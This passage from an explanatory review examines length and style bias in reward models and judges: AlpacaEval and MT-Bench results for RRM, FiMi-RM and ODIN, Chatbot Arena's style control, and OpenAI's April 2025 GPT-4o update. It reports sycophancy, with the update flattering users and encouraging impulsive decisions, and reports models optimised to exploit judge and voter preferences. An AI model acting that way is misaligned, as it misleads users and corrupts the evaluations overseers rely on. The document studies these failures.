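| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 1,089 / 757 | 61.7 / 67.3 | 58.6 / 62.2 |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma-2-9B | Best of 8 | 756 / 534 | 65.8 / 67.8 | 62.9 / 66.7 |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma-2-9B | DPO | 1,135 / 773 | 59.8 / 61.6 | 57.4 / 59.5 |

The two groups of win rates aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues compared their policies with GPT-4 Turbo, while Zhao and colleagues compared theirs with the same policies before this selection or training, which are much easier to beat. The judges also differed, with GPT-4 Turbo used in the first group and GPT-4 in the second.

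The uncorrected win rates are the more persuasive evidence for RRM and FiMi-RM. GPT-4's length bias should have counted against these policies, whose answers were 15% to 42% shorter than the baseline's, yet they won more often in all seven comparisons. A shared preference for length can't explain that, but a shared preference for some other cue, such as bold text, remains possible because the papers report only length.

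ODIN's policy won fewer comparisons than the baseline before the results were corrected for length, but far more afterwards. GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench support the corrected result. ODIN's policy scored 8.39 out of 10, RRM's scored 8.31 and the baseline scored 7.27.

RRM's best-of-n figures need some caution because they may include a mistake. The average length is exactly 1,770 characters for both best-of-8 and best-of-64, which would be quite a coincidence. That is also shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's average of 2,049 characters on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, so correcting for length should normally have raised the win rate, but for best-of-8 the correction lowered it from 53.2% to 47.7%.

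Liu and colleagues also trained a DPO policy with a version of RRM that left out the tied pairs. This policy did almost as well as the one trained with the full RRM, with a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% and a slightly higher MT-Bench score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to one taken from another prompt.

Zhao and colleagues report one check that doesn't rely on a language-model judge. IFEval uses instructions that a program can verify, such as writing a minimum number of words. FiMi-RM's DPO policies followed every instruction in 19.0% and 19.6% of the prompts, compared with 17.4% and 18.0% for the baselines. Each difference amounts to about nine prompts, so this is mild evidence that the shorter answers weren't worse. On held-out preference pairs, the Qwen reward model was 0.4 points less accurate after debiasing,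 though the policies trained with it were better. If the win rates are right, accuracy on such pairs is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work in training.

The original experiments in *ODIN* instead plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers. The policies were versions of Vicuna-7B trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms under many settings. GPT-4 compared their answers to 300 prompts with those of Vicuna-7B before this training, judging each pair in both orders. The best ODIN policies scored higher than the best ordinary ones at every average length from 210 tokens upwards. The test was demanding because the ordinary policies had a larger search budget and extra techniques such as an explicit length penalty.

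It is also the only one of the three studies to report human judgments of its policies. For 60 prompts, eight students compared answers from policies matched for average length, and they preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths tested. Matching the lengths removes the most obvious bias that people and GPT-4 could share. But the human study is small, and its rating guidelines included brevity. The policies hardly differed on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers say that ODIN could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks.

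### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People can overrate long answers too, and a public leaderboard gives developers a reason to exploit this. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena introduced style control, the site's correction for length and formatting. It measures each feature as a proportion:

(feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

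Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the features to make their effects comparable. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so if two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would have about a 56% chance of winning. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, but it rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the model, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

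GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also describes Llama-3.1-405B as rising substantially, but in its table the model stays 6th overall and moves only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

LMSYS acknowledged that the regression can't fully separate length from quality, since step-by-step reasoning, for example, can increase both. It planned randomised trials to address this.

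Both corrections were still in use in 2026. Zhao and colleagues presented length-controlled AlpacaEval results at a conference that July. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* indicates that style control had become the default for at least some rankings by August 2025, when Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard. Style seemed to affect votes differently there, so Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference. Scale AI also uses style control on its competing leaderboard (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

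New ways of collecting votes can introduce new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its one-model conversations into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, perhaps because the style matched. Arena added a term for each bias in May.

A developer can also train for whatever voters like, including features that no correction covers. In an April 2025 statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Arena disclosed that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also changed its policies and added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

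### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a reward in a deployed product involves an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

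OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

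A small change in weights can be enough to make training favour flattery. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 higher on user feedback. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal and 0.3 on feedback, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, it scores 0.1 higher, and training now pushes the policy towards flattery even though neither signal has become more biased. The audits of preference data found only a modest preference for agreement in most datasets, but a modest preference can have a large effect under optimisation.

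OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well on its standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly repeated the signal used to train the update. Grading a policy with a judge that shares its reward model's bias has the same flaw. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' responses were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

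OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than about consequences. OpenAI made several changes in the same update, and neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". In its first account, it also says it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so it isn't clear exactly what was new. The suspect signal came from users, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the primary signal came from a language-model judge, what data trained it, or whether anyone had tested it for bias.

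Other disclosures about graders are similarly partial. One of Arena's measures of AI agents counts how often their command-line instructions fail. In October 2026, Arena replaced the set of rules behind this measure with a language-model judge. The rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed errors hidden inside longer commands. Arena explained these faults and said that the judge is more accurate, but gave no error rate for either method in its announcement. Arena says its ranking software has been open source since February 2026, so outsiders can check how it turns votes into scores. To check the new judge, they would need its verdicts on commands that people had also labelled.
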